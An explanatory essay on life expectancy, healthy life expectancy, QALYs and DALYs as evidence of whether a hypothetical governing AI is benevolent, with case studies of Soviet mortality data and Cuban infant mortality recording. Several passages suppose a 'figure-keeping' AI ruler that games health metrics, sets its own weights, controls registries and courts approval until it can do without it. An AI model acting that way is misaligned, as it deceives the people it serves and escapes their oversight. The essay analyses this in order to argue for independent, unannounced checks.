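# Life expectancy and health-adjusted life years as evidence that an AI governs well

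## What the health measures count and when they are evidence about a ruler

Life expectancy is the most familiar measure of how long a country's people live. Health economists and epidemiologists have added measures that also count illness, chiefly healthy life expectancy, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) and the disability-adjusted life year (DALY). Agencies use these measures to compare countries, track change over time and decide which treatments are worth their cost. Citizens and historians also use them to judge governments, reasoning that a state whose people live long and healthy lives must be doing some things well.

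An AI system could one day face the same test. A governing AI is an AI system, real or imagined, that holds lasting authority over decisions affecting a whole population. Suppose one reports that life expectancy has risen from 71 to 81 since it took office, and the people under it must decide what to conclude about it. The rise is large by present standards. ONS, Britain's national statistics office, projects that life expectancy at birth in the UK will grow by only 5.0 years for women and 5.6 for men between 2024 and 2074. One possible explanation for the ten-year rise is that the AI wishes its people well. How good that explanation is depends partly on what life expectancy measures.

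### One year's deaths

The number in such a report would almost certainly be period life expectancy, the average age at death of an imaginary group of people who face a given year's death rates at every age. Statisticians calculate it with a life table, which starts with a group of newborns, here 1,000, and applies that year's chance of dying at each age to them in turn. The table below does this for the year before the AI took office and for the year of its report. The death rates are invented, and the age bands are twenty years wide to keep the table short.

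| Age | Chance of dying, before | Alive at start, before | Years lived, before | Chance of dying, after | Alive at start, after | Years lived, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 5.0% | 1,000 | 19,500 | 1.0% | 1,000 | 19,900 |
| 20–40 | 5.3% | 950 | 18,500 | 1.0% | 990 | 19,700 |
| 40–60 | 11.1% | 900 | 17,000 | 5.1% | 980 | 19,100 |
| 60–80 | 50.0% | 800 | 12,000 | 30.1% | 930 | 15,800 |
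| 80–100 | 100% | 400 | 4,000 | 100% | 650 | 6,500 |
| Total | | | 71,000 | | | 81,000 |

In the earlier year, 5.0 percent of the 1,000 newborns die before they turn 20, so 950 reach that age. Of those, 5.3 percent die before 40, which leaves 900, and so on down the column. If people who die within a band do so halfway through it on average, the group lives 20 × (1,000 + 950) ÷ 2 = 19,500 years in the first band. The bands total 71,000 years, or 71.0 per newborn. The later year's death rates give 81.0. Of the 10,000 added years, 6,300 fall after age 60, when illness is most common.

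No one will live a whole life at the death rates in this table. A girl born in the year of the report faces that year's death rate for infants, but at 60 she will face the death rate for 60-year-olds six decades later. The Dutch statistics office's *Life expectancy* (CBS, 2026) therefore treats the period figure as primarily a summary of mortality in one year. It can be a poor forecast of how long people will live. ONS compared it with cohort life expectancy, which follows people born in the same year through the death rates they actually face, using projections for future years. For people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000, the period figure was 8 to 10 years too low, an error about as large as the AI's entire claimed rise.

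A one-year summary can also jump while hardly anyone's life gets longer. Suppose the AI halves every death rate for a single year, perhaps by closing the roads and cancelling dangerous work, and then lets the rates return. Period life expectancy rises sharply for that year. Yet a man whose chance of dying that year fell from 2 percent to 1 percent, and who could expect another 20 years if he survived, gains on average only 0.01 × 20 years, or about ten weeks. The choice of starting year can also mislead. If it fell during an epidemic, part of the ten-year gain is recovery that would have happened under any ruler. ONS cautions that death rates in a pandemic may not persist, and its life tables pool three years of deaths to damp smaller swings such as a bad winter of flu.

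### The same population with its illnesses included

Life expectancy gives a year in a coma the same value as a year of hill-walking. Healthy life expectancy corrects for this by reducing the years that people live in poor health according to their severity. The usual way to calculate it is Sullivan's method, which goes back to a US government report of 1971. It needs a life table and a survey of how much ill health there is at each age:

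healthy life expectancy = sum over age bands of [years lived in the band × (1 − average health loss in the band)] ÷ number of newborns

The average health loss is the share of people who are ill multiplied by how severe their illness is. If 40 percent of a band have a condition that takes away half of full health, the loss is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Here are the two invented years again, with invented health losses.

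| Age | Health loss, before | Healthy years, before | Health loss, after | Healthy years, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0.05 | 18,525 | 0.10 | 17,910 |
| 20–40 | 0.05 | 17,575 | 0.15 | 16,745 |
| 40–60 | 0.10 | 15,300 | 0.25 | 14,325 |
| 60–80 | 0.20 | 9,600 | 0.40 | 9,480 |
| 80–100 | 0.40 | 2,400 | 0.60 | 2,600 |
| Per newborn | | 63.4 | | 61.1 |

Life expectancy rose by ten years, but healthy life expectancy fell by more than two. The morbidity gap, which is life expectancy minus healthy life expectancy, grew from 7.6 years to 19.9. If illness at each age had stayed the same, healthy life expectancy would have risen by about eight years. An announcement that life expectancy rose by ten years therefore doesn't show whether healthy life expectancy rose or fell.

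*Health Expectancy Calculation by the Sullivan Method* (Jagger, Hauet and Brouard, 2001) works through the figures for women in England and Wales in 1988. It uses a simpler version of the measure, which counts people as disabled if they need help with at least one basic daily activity and as not disabled otherwise. A woman of 80 could expect 8.16 more years, 4.89 of them free of disability. Australia officially uses the version weighted by severity, which its national health statistics agency, the AIHW, describes in *Health adjusted life-expectancy (HALE)*.

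Sullivan's method can mislead about a new ruler because its survey counts everyone who is ill now, including people who fell ill decades ago. Jagger and colleagues note that when the rate of new illness changes quickly, the number of people who are ill lags behind, and the method may then overstate or understate healthy life. Eurostat, the statistics office of the European Union, says the figure holds for an individual only if present levels of ill health stay stable throughout their life. An AI in its fifth year of rule would get credit or blame for much that happened before it took office.

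### One patient, four measures

The QALY and the DALY allow the same kind of accounting for a single treatment. A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a quality weight, a number for how good a health state is, with 1 for full health, 0 for being dead and negative values for states that people consider worse than death. For someone who passes through several states:

QALYs = (years in state A × quality weight of A) + (years in state B × quality weight of B) + …

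A DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, give its two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

Years of life lost = number of deaths at a given age × remaining life expectancy at that age

Years lived with disability = number of people with the condition × disability weight × years they have it

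The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss as bad as being dead. Remaining life expectancy comes from the country's own life table or, in worldwide comparisons, from a reference table built from the longest remaining life expectancy recorded in any country at each age. QALYs measure the health people have and DALYs measure the health they lack, so more QALYs or fewer DALYs is better.

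Suppose a woman of 70 has cancer. Without treatment, she will live 6 years at a quality weight of 0.8. With a drug, she would live 8 years but lose most of her sight, and her quality weight would be 0.5. Suppose also that the disability weight is 0.1 without the drug and 0.2 with it, and that the reference table gives a woman of 76 another 14.0 years to live and a woman of 78 another 12.5.

| Measure | Without the drug | With the drug | Verdict on the drug |
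|---|---|---|---|
| Years lived | 6 | 8 | gain of 2 |
| QALYs | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 8 × 0.5 = 4.0 | loss of 0.8 |
| DALYs | 14.0 + 6 × 0.1 = 14.6 | 12.5 + 8 × 0.2 = 14.1 | gain of 0.5 |
| Healthy years, as in Sullivan's method | 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 | 8 × 0.8 = 6.4 | gain of 1.0 |

Living to 78 instead of 76 adds two years of life but removes only 1.5 years of life lost, because a woman who has reached 78 can expect to die at a later age than one who has reached 76. The weights cause a larger disagreement between the measures. Turner and colleagues advise against treating a disability weight as one minus the quality weight. Since 2010 the people who set disability weights have aimed to measure loss of health alone, while quality weights express how much people would give up to avoid a state, including its effects on their daily lives. Loss of sight can therefore count for little under disability weights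 and a good deal under quality weights. An official could make this drug look better, without saying anything false, by choosing DALYs.

Weighting by quality has the same effect on figures for whole populations. Turner and colleagues quote estimates for England in which men live 79.67 years on average and women 83.33. After weighting by quality, men have 68.21 years and women 68.24, so the gap falls from 3.66 years to 0.03.

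### Where quality weights come from

A health economist can get a quality weight by asking people what they would give up or risk for full health. In a time trade-off, the respondent compares ten years in a poor state of health with a shorter time in full health. If seven healthy years seem as good as ten years in the poor state, the poor state's weight is 0.7. In a standard gamble, the respondent compares living in the poor state for certain with a treatment that either restores full health or kills. If the respondent is indifferent when the chance of success is 70 percent, the weight is again 0.7.

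Both exercises are slow, so most studies give patients a questionnaire and convert the answers with a value set, a formula fitted to trades that members of the public made earlier. The standard British questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, has five headings (mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression) with five levels each, which makes 3,125 possible states. *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for the interviews behind the current British weights. For a state the respondent considers worse than death, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten years in that state. If the respondent thinks the whole twenty years are only as good as six years of full health, the state's weight is (6 − 10) ÷ 10 = −0.4.

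*A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) gives the finished formula, which is based on 1,200 interviews in which each person valued ten states. The worst state has a weight of −0.567. *EQ-5D population norms for England* (Cheng, Li and Thakumar, 2026) applied the formula to a national survey. The average adult scored 0.891, and 1.2 percent of adults scored below zero, so their continued survival in that state lowers the QALY total.

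Changing the formula can change the results substantially. NICE, the body that advises the English health service on which treatments to fund, has used the new weights since August 2026. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) tested them on 39 past decisions, keeping the drugs and patients the same. The cost of gaining one QALY fell by a median of 12 percent for cancer drugs and rose by a median of 59 percent for drugs that treat other conditions without lengthening life. NICE had good reasons for the change, since the old weights dated from interviews in the early 1990s, and it published the effects and invited comment. A governing AI that set its own weights could change its results in the same way, perhaps without consulting anyone.

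### What the QALY takes for granted

Multiplying years by a weight makes sense only if people's preferences meet certain conditions. People must be willing to give up the same share of their remaining years for a given improvement in health, so someone who would give up 2 of 10 years to be cured would also give up 8 of 40. The value of a health state must also not depend on how long it lasts, so a year of severe pain has the same weight whether it is the only one or the twentieth in a row. Turner and colleagues add that people must be neutral about risk, valuing a guaranteed extra year exactly as much as a coin toss between two extra years and none. Adding up QALYs across a population also requires judging that every QALY counts equally, whoever gets it and however they get it.

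People do not reliably behave this way. In *Preparatory study for the revaluation of the EQ-5D tariff* (2014), Mulhern, Bansback and colleagues gave 6,000 people paired choices online and found that the value of a health state varied with its duration, but in no clear pattern, so there is no simple correction. Turner and colleagues report that studies of survival gambles consistently find that people are not neutral about risk. NICE does not count every QALY equally either, since it multiplies the QALYs from a treatment by 1.2 or 1.7 when the condition is severe enough. The value given to a health state may also depend on who is asked. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pointed out that people who become paraplegic suffer badly at first and then partly adapt, which members of the public tend not to foresee.

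Disagreement over the weights hardly matters to the QALY as a test of a ruler if people live longer and are also healthier at every age, because any sensible weights will show a gain. It matters when length and quality of life move in opposite directions. The woman in the example gains from the drug if her weight with it is above 0.6 and loses if it is below, and real value sets disagree by amounts not far short of the margin in her case. Cheng and colleagues scored the same survey answers with two value sets, and people who described their health as very bad averaged 0.243 under one and 0.313 under the other. An AI that lengthened life but worsened health somewhat could therefore be judged a success or a failure depending on whose interviews were used to set the weights.

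### Three rulers with the same good figure

Suppose the figures show the ten-year rise in life expectancy, and the people under the AI want to know whether it is benevolent. Life expectancy is a proxy, something they can measure in place of what they care about. The rise is evidence of benevolence only if it is more likely under a benevolent ruler than under the other rulers they might have.

At least three kinds of ruler might produce good health figures. A benevolent ruler aims at the good of its people and lengthens their lives because long life is usually part of that good. A competent but indifferent ruler has some other aim, such as high output, and runs its hospitals well because healthy workers serve that aim, just as working power stations do. A figure-keeping ruler tries to improve the numbers because people judge it by them. It may want approval for its own sake, or it may need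 approval to stay in power until it can do without it.

*High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a Cold Takes blog post about making advanced AI trustworthy, describes a closely parallel hiring problem. An eight-year-old must hire an adult to run a company and look after the child's life and money. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child in the short run even if that harms the child later, and some want the money and power for themselves. All of them have reason to do well at the interview. A ruler that keeps the health figures could be like either of the last two kinds of applicant, and both kinds might produce the same life table while they are being judged.

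The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. A ratio of 1 means that the observation favours neither hypothesis, and the further the ratio is from 1, the more the observation favours one over the other. The probabilities below are invented, and each ruler is assumed to be equally likely before the observation.

| Ruler | Probability before the report | Chance that this ruler reports a ten-year rise | Probability after the report |
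|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Competent but indifferent | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Figure-keeping | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.44 |

A benevolent ruler gets 0.6 because it may fail, and because it may also spend on things like schooling or relieving pain that isn't fatal, and let people take risks such as climbing mountains. A figure-keeping ruler gets 0.8 because it puts all its resources into raising the measured figure. The ratio of benevolent to indifferent is 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, which is weak evidence for benevolence. The ratio of benevolent to figure-keeping is 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75, which is weak evidence against it. The last column is each starting probability multiplied by the chance beside it, then divided by the sum of all three products. The two effects cancel exactly, so even after the most impressive public health result in living memory, the probability that the AI is benevolent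 is still one third.

Good health figures are strong evidence that somebody capable is in charge. If a capable ruler had a 0.6 chance of producing the reported rise and an incompetent one had a 0.05 chance, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12.

One could object that 0.8 is far too high, since lengthening life is difficult and the surest way to do it is to look after people. If a figure-keeping ruler had only a 0.3 chance of managing the rise, the probability of benevolence would go up from 33 percent to 46 percent. The argument therefore depends on this chance, which in turn depends on how many ways there are to improve the figure without improving lives. Deaths are fairly hard to fake where independent registrars count them, but easy where the ruler does the counting. Measures that include illness are easier to distort. Jagger and colleagues warn that estimates of ill health are very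 sensitive to whether the interview takes place face to face, by telephone or by post, and that some surveys leave out people in institutions. If a survey leaves them out, moving frail people into institutions would raise healthy life expectancy without making anyone healthier. People may also live longer but lose things the measure doesn't count, such as the freedom to go out.

Better evidence would come from something the AI did not expect anyone to check. Suppose inspectors it does not control make an unannounced survey of untreated pain among people too old to work. Whether this pain is treated affects neither the workers' output nor the headline figure. Suppose also that, whatever the life table looks like, the chance of a good result is 0.6 under a benevolent ruler, 0.3 under an indifferent one and 0.1 under a figure-keeping one. A good result would then raise the probability of benevolence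 from 33 percent to 64, and a bad one would lower it to 19. The survey covers far fewer people than the life table but is much better evidence of whether the ruler is benevolent. This is true only while the survey is unexpected, because a figure-keeping ruler that learns of it will start treating pain in the places where inspectors go.

A ruler's motives matter for the years ahead, though not for the years already lived. Someone who thinks an AI should have authority simply because it can save many lives may say that motives are irrelevant, since the people it saved would otherwise be dead. A person cured by an indifferent ruler is indeed as well as one cured by a kind ruler. But an indifferent ruler looks after its workers only until it has machines that do the work more cheaply, and a ruler that keeps the health figures up to stay in power does so only while somebody can remove it.

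## The Soviet Union: rising death rates that exposed a failing government

The three rulers in the invented example all want good health figures, so none has a reason to let death rates rise. A long rise therefore suggests a ruler that can't prevent it or doesn't care enough to try. The best-known example of such a rise is the Soviet Union of the 1970s.

Soviet health figures had once been a source of pride. Nicholas Eberstadt, an American scholar of population, wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that life expectancy in Russia was perhaps 30 years in 1897. By the late 1950s, Soviet life expectancy was 68.7 years, higher than in the United States. The gains stopped in the mid-1960s. According to the CIA's *Notes on "Some Causes of Rising Mortality in the USSR"* (1982), male life expectancy fell from 66 in 1965 to 62 in 1980, while women's stayed at about 74.

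The economic figures showed little sign of this. *Reassessing the Standard of Living in the Soviet Union* (Brainerd, 2003) compared Western estimates of Soviet growth with death records from the Soviet archives. Output per head grew by about 2 percent a year in the 1970s, about as fast as in the United States and other rich countries, and household consumption grew too. Yet in Russia, the largest Soviet republic, the death rate of men aged 40 to 44 rose by nearly 50 percent between 1959 and 1979, and in Moscow it rose by more than 60 percent.

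Few people could have known this at the time. The Soviet statistical agency stopped publishing infant mortality rates and other mortality data in the mid-1970s and released little more for about ten years. It also withheld the age breakdown of the 1979 census, which outsiders needed to calculate death rates by age.

### Reconstructing the infant death rate

In 1980 Christopher Davis, a specialist in Soviet health care, and Murray Feshbach, an expert on the Soviet population, published *Rising Infant Mortality in the USSR in the 1970s*, using material the Soviets had released. Official figures showed infant mortality, the number of deaths before the first birthday per 1,000 live births, rising by more than a third between 1970 and 1975. Davis and Feshbach pieced together rates for 1975 and 1976 from scattered reports, then adjusted the series to Western definitions.

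The adjustment was necessary because Soviet rules left out some of the babies most likely to die. According to Brainerd and Malkova's *Alcohol in the Family* (2024), officials recorded a miscarriage when a baby who was born before 28 weeks, weighed under 1,000 grams or measured under 35 centimetres died within seven days. Davis and Feshbach estimated that about 14 percent of infant deaths were missing from the official count. NZPA's *Report throws new light on infant mortality* (1981), a news agency story about a Worldwatch Institute study, put the Soviet infant mortality rate at 26 in 1971 and 36 in 1976. Feshbach thought it might have reached 40 by the end of the decade, when the rates in Western Europe and the United States were below 13.

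Davis and Feshbach checked whether a change in who was having children could explain the rise in infant mortality. More births were taking place in the Central Asian republics, where the rate was higher, and more were first births, which are riskier, but both effects were too small to explain the rise. Davis and Feshbach blamed drinking and smoking by mothers, repeated abortions, influenza, poor infant formula and poor medical care.

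Their reconstruction came close to the figures the state had withheld. After the state resumed publishing them, *Infant mortality in the USSR* (1989), an article in a Soviet paediatric journal, gave the rise between 1972 and 1976 as 37.1 percent. But the state's figures could also be wrong.

### How much of the rise was real

*Infant Mortality in the Soviet Union* (1986), by the American demographers Barbara Anderson and Brian Silver, judges the evidence for any real increase after 1971 to be weak. Anderson and Silver pointed out that better record-keeping can raise the reported infant mortality rate even if no more babies die than before. Suppose that 1,000 babies are born in a district and 40 die in their first year, 12 of them so early that nobody registers either the birth or the death. The reported rate is 28 deaths among 988 births, or 28.3 per 1,000. If the district starts registering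 every birth and death, the reported rate rises to 40.0, an increase of 41 percent.

Soviet records contain signs of this kind of error. The 1989 article reports that infant mortality rose by 55.5 percent in the countryside, where registration was poorest, and by 23.6 percent in towns. Anderson and Silver (1997), in *Issues of Data Quality in Assessing Mortality Trends and Levels*, add that local officials sometimes recorded infant deaths in the thirteenth month of life so that they didn't count as infant deaths. Critics suspect Cuba of a different reclassification that also lowers its infant mortality rate. In a letter to The New York Review of Books replying to Eberstadt, a reader noted that Soviet death rates at ages one to four fell by 5 percent while infant mortality rose by 36 percent. A collapse in the care of small children should have raised both rates. If officials had stopped moving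 deaths past the first birthday, infant mortality would have risen and the death rate at ages one to four would have fallen.

Better registration can't explain the whole rise in infant mortality, because Moscow had registered births and deaths almost completely for decades and its rate still rose by 14 percent between 1971 and 1975. A demographer writing under the pseudonym Maksudov, whose article accompanies the CIA memo, reached a similar figure for the whole country. He used the national rate and the published rates for Russia, Ukraine and the Baltic republics to calculate the average for Central Asia and the Caucasus. That average had stayed flat for 12 years and then jumped by 50 percent in four, which he found hard to believe. He assumed that the true rise there was about 10 percent, as in Russia and Ukraine, and that officials had earlier missed about 30 percent of infant deaths. This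 reduced his estimate of the national rise to between 10 and 15 percent.

So perhaps a third of the reported rise in infant mortality was real. That was still a poor result at a time when nearly every other country with reliable figures was cutting its rate. Almost all of the reported rise in deaths among adult men was real. Anderson and Silver, who doubted the infant figures, accept the increase among Russian men after the mid-1960s. Deaths at working ages were registered fairly reliably, and some of the largest increases were in Moscow and the industrial regions around it.

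### Todd's prediction of collapse

Emmanuel Todd, a young French demographer, predicted in *La chute finale* (1976) that the world would watch the Soviet Union dissolve in "ten, twenty or thirty years," as quoted in Reaction's *Russia's dire demographic situation exposes a deeply dysfunctional society*. Todd gave less weight than other observers to total output and military strength and more to infant mortality and suicide, which he took as signs of the society's underlying condition. He also noticed that the state had stopped publishing the infant mortality rate, according to The Aquila Report's *Will the End of Protestantism Be the End of America*.

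The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, 15 years after the book. The forecast was impressive, but it supports the method less than it seems to. Much of the recorded rise in infant mortality came from better counting, and Eberstadt observed that official Soviet statistics omitted suicide, so there was little evidence about its trend. The economists Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller also report that Russian male life expectancy fell from 64.2 to 57.6 years between 1990 and 1994. The new Russian state survived this fall, which was larger than the Soviet Union's over 15 years. Death rates are therefore better evidence of how well a government serves its people than of how long it will last.

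### Sen's case for counting deaths

The economist Amartya Sen defended this more modest use in "Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure" (1998). He argued that people value life for itself and need it to enjoy anything else they value. He added that death rates can reveal neglect that doesn't show up in income figures.

Nearly everyone agrees that survival is valuable, but many people knowingly give up some of it. A man may drink vodka even though he knows it is shortening his life, so a government could argue that its death rate reflects its people's tastes. This argument was weak for the Soviet government because it controlled the production, sale and price of alcohol, and got 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from it.

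A rise in death rates counts against a ruler more heavily than an equal fall counts in its favour because, as Sen points out, survival is a condition of other goods. A man who dies at 42 loses every other good that the rest of his life would have held, while living to 80 gives him only the chance of them, since his ruler may deny him most.

The Soviet case only partly supports the claim about hidden neglect. The deaths did not show up in income figures, and Eberstadt cites an estimate that health care's share of national output fell from 9.8 percent in 1955 to 7.5 percent in 1977. But output per head grew by about 3.3 percent a year over that period, so health spending per person would still have risen by roughly half. Anderson and Silver find no obvious change in health spending, pollution or policy around 1964, when life expectancy began to fall. Brainerd compared Russian regions and found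 only tentative links between men's deaths and either alcohol or shortages of consumer goods. The death rates showed that something had gone badly wrong but not what, and a planner who responded by building more hospitals might have achieved little.

### The anti-alcohol campaign of 1985

A national campaign against drinking soon gave better evidence about one cause of the rising death rates, alcohol. The government announced the campaign in May 1985, two months after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. From 1 June, shops could sell alcohol only between 2 and 7 p.m., restaurants could not serve spirits, and the minimum drinking age rose from 18 to 21. The government raised alcohol prices by 25 percent that August and by another 20 percent a year later, until half a litre of vodka cost about a day's pay.

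*The Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Variations in Russian Mortality* (Shkolnikov and Nemtsov, 1997) gives the results for Russia. Its consumption figures include an estimate for home-made spirits.

| Year | Pure alcohol per person | Male life expectancy | Female life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 14.2 litres | 61.7 | 73.0 |
| 1987 | 10.6 litres | 64.9 | 74.3 |
| 1992 | about 14 litres | 62.0 | 73.8 |

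State sales fell by nearly two thirds, but people made so much alcohol at home that real consumption fell by only a quarter. Men's life expectancy still rose by 3.2 years in three years. Shkolnikov and Nemtsov attribute this to the campaign because nothing else in public health changed so abruptly. Deaths from accidents, violence and heart disease fell, while deaths from cancer, which respond slowly to changes in drinking, stayed almost the same. Men's deaths had risen earlier, and one explanation is that war permanently damaged the health of those who fought in it or grew up during it. The speed of the improvement counts against this, because such damage would not have eased within months.

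Brainerd and Malkova tested the campaign's effect by comparing regions, expecting it to have done the most where drinking had killed the most people beforehand. In the regions with the highest earlier death rates from alcohol, deaths fell by at least 8 percent in 1986 relative to the regions with the lowest. The true effect was probably larger, since the campaign also reduced drinking in the comparison regions.

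Shkolnikov and Nemtsov estimate that the campaign prevented between about 600,000 and 1.25 million deaths from 1985 to 1992, depending on whether death rates would otherwise have stayed at their 1980 to 1984 average, followed their earlier trend, or stayed at the high level of 1984. Some of the people saved may have died soon afterwards. Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that the end of the campaign, more than the shock of the change to a market economy, may explain the surge in deaths in the early 1990s.

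The government abandoned the campaign because it was unpopular and the lost revenue hurt the budget. At the end of 1987 the leadership decided to produce more alcohol, and in October 1988 the party resolved to stop enforcing the rules. By 1992 nearly all of the gain in male life expectancy had disappeared.

The episode strengthens the case against the Soviet government because it shows that the state could have prevented many of the earlier deaths but chose revenue instead. Prevention took severe measures, however, as a milder campaign in 1972 had no noticeable effect on deaths, according to *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia*.

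It is harder to say whether Russians were better off under the restrictions. They queued for hours and drank behind closed doors. In the hardest-hit regions the divorce rate rose by at least 10 percent, though some of those divorces may have freed people from bad marriages. Grant Miller, one of the economists who studied the campaign, told Medical Xpress (2011) that "welfare and health are not exactly the same thing". A governing AI that needed neither alcohol revenue nor public approval could have kept the restrictions in force for decades. Its life expectancy figures would have looked better than Gorbachev's, whether or not its people thought the restrictions were worth it.

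### Bad figures and missing figures

The fall in male life expectancy was strong evidence against the Soviet government because it lasted 15 years while the country was largely at peace, its output was growing, and men in comparable countries were living longer.

The missing statistics were also evidence. Maksudov recalled that Soviet propaganda had used rising life expectancy as proof that socialism worked. When a government advertises a figure while it is good and then stops publishing it, people can reasonably suspect that it has turned bad. Suppose such a government publishes 95 percent of its good figures and 40 percent of its bad ones. It then withholds 5 percent of the good figures and 60 percent of the bad ones, so a bad figure is 12 times as likely to be withheld as a good one. If a government never publishes any figures, their absence is not evidence either way.

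When a government stops publishing a statistic, that is evidence of what officials feared it would show, and they can be mistaken. The Soviet government hid a rise in recorded infant deaths that was largely due to better record-keeping. An honest statistical office might also suspend a series while it corrects errors, but it could say so and let outsiders examine the raw counts. The Soviet agency did neither, and it also withheld the more reliable figures for adults.

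Davis and Feshbach could fill part of the gap because fragments of the data kept appearing in Soviet publications. A governing AI that ran every registry and controlled every journal could withhold even the fragments. If it refused to let independent registrars count the deaths, its people would have the same reason for suspicion that the missing tables gave in the 1970s.

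## Cuba: low infant mortality under a government that citizens cannot remove

Cubans can't vote out the Communist government that has ruled since the 1959 revolution. For decades it has publicised an infant mortality rate that was among the lowest in the Americas, whereas the Soviet government hid its rate when it rose. Cuba's leaders regard the rate as a telling sign of what their social policies have done for people, according to *Mortality Decline in Cuba, 1900–1959*. When foreigners criticise Cuba's human rights record, the government cites scholars' praise for its health care, as the anthropologist Katherine Hirschfeld noted in *Re-examining the Cuban Health Care System* (2007).

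### The record that admirers cite

*Infant Mortality Rate as a Measure of a Country's Health* (Gonzalez and Gilleskie, 2017) compares Cuba with the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 2001 to 2011. Cuba reported an average of 5.45 infant deaths per 1,000 live births, and the OECD countries reported 4.28. Cuba's rate was 18 percent below that of the United States. The OECD's output per head was almost nine times Cuba's, or 2.4 times after adjusting for Cuba's lower prices. The smaller gap makes Cuba's result less surprising, but still unusual. Cuba's life expectancy was 78.8 years in 2020, according to Infobae's *La esperanza de vida en Cuba cayó a su nivel más bajo* (2026).

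Admirers credit the health system for Cuba's low infant mortality, and its critics agree that the system is large. *Making sense of dictatorships and health outcomes* (Geloso, Berdine and Powell, 2020) reports 782 doctors per 100,000 Cubans in 2015, close to three times the American ratio. Care also reaches nearly everyone. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *Prenatal Health in Cuba* says it is hard to imagine a Cuban woman of any race, region or income reaching the third trimester without having seen a doctor.

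How much credit the government deserves depends on what would have happened without the revolution. Economists estimate this with a synthetic control, an average of other countries weighted to resemble Cuba before 1959. *Long-Term Health and Human Capital Effects of Universal Health Care* (Mellace and Spruk, 2026) uses former European colonies in the Americas and finds that infant mortality was 15 to 29 percent lower in Cuba than in the synthetic control. It finds a smaller and less certain effect on adult lifespans. *The Cuban Revolution and Infant Mortality* (Bologna Pavlik and Geloso, 2018) uses the same technique and finds that Cuban infant mortality at first rose relative to the synthetic control, and that the gap later closed only partly.

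### How an infant death becomes a fetal death

The infant mortality rate leaves out babies who die before birth. A late fetal death is a death in the womb after 22 weeks of pregnancy, or at a weight of at least 500 grams. An early neonatal death is a death in the first seven days after birth, and it counts towards infant mortality. If a baby born at 26 weeks gasps for a few minutes and dies, but the doctor records a stillbirth, the infant mortality rate will be lower than it should be, and few people outside the delivery room could know.

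Recording early neonatal deaths as late fetal deaths does not change their combined number, but it raises the ratio of late fetal to early neonatal deaths. The two kinds of death share many causes, and countries with more of one usually have more of the other. In European data for 2004, collected under common definitions, the ratio ranged from 1.04 in Denmark to 3.03 in Spain. Cuba reported 1,675 late fetal deaths and 271 early neonatal deaths that year, a ratio of about six. Its early neonatal rate was lower than Germany's, but its late fetal rate was twice that of Latvia, which had the highest rate in the European sample.

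Gonzalez and Gilleskie, extending a method that Gonzalez had published in 2015, calculated how many early neonatal deaths Cuba should have reported. They assumed that officials had the combined total right, at 1,946, and that the true ratio lay within the European range. Then:

early neonatal deaths = 1,946 ÷ (1 + true ratio)

A ratio of 3.03 gives 483 early neonatal deaths instead of 271. Another 465 infants died after their first week, which makes 948 infant deaths among 127,192 live births, or 7.45 per 1,000. Gonzalez and Gilleskie also predicted Cuba's ratio from characteristics such as its abortion rate and share of underweight babies, as an alternative to using the European extremes. Their best prediction was 1.37, with a 95 percent interval from 0.77 to 2.97.

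| Ratio of late fetal to early neonatal deaths | Early neonatal deaths | Infant deaths | Infant mortality rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 (as reported) | 271 | 736 | 5.79 |
| 3.03 (highest in Europe) | 483 | 948 | 7.45 |
| 1.37 (best prediction) | 820 | 1,285 | 10.11 |
| 1.04 (lowest in Europe) | 955 | 1,420 | 11.16 |
| 0.77 (lower end of prediction) | 1,101 | 1,566 | 12.31 |

The smallest of these corrections raises the official rate by 29 percent, and the largest more than doubles it. If Cuba also left some deaths out of the combined total, the true rate was even higher.

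The weaker assumption is that Cuba's true ratio must resemble Europe's. The Cuban ratio was above 4 in every year from 1996 to 2012, so a coding error in a single year can't explain the gap. Cuba might have counted late abortions as fetal deaths, but its official definitions appear to exclude them. Prenatal screening is another innocent explanation, since ending pregnancies with fatal defects prevents some early neonatal deaths. Screening may explain part of the gap, but to explain all of it, Cuban screening would have had to prevent about 280 more of these deaths a year than European screening did, which seems too many.

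Gonzalez and Gilleskie also acknowledge that the ratio doesn't show why doctors misrecorded deaths. Honest doctors disagree about borderline cases. In *Variation in classification of live birth with newborn period death*, Woods, Davis and colleagues (2014) found that the hospital where a birth took place in North Carolina affected whether staff recorded a fetal or an infant death, even after allowing for differences between the mothers and babies. But such inconsistency exists in Europe too, and no European country in the sample had a ratio much above 3.

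The correction also weakens the comparison with a synthetic Cuba. If Mellace and Spruk's infant mortality rates for Cuba are too low by even 29 percent, the corrected rates would be between 9 percent below and 9 percent above those of the synthetic Cuba.

### Targets, abortions and maternity homes

Cuban doctors have a motive for misrecording deaths, because the state sets them infant mortality targets. OnCuba News reported an official list of provinces that had missed their targets, including Havana with a rate of 4.9 and Matanzas with 4.1. The Communist Party demanded immediate action when the rate in Guantánamo province reached 14 in the first eight months of 2026 (Pena, 2026, *Guantánamo Faces Critical Infant Mortality Rates as Communist Party Demands "Immediate" Action*).

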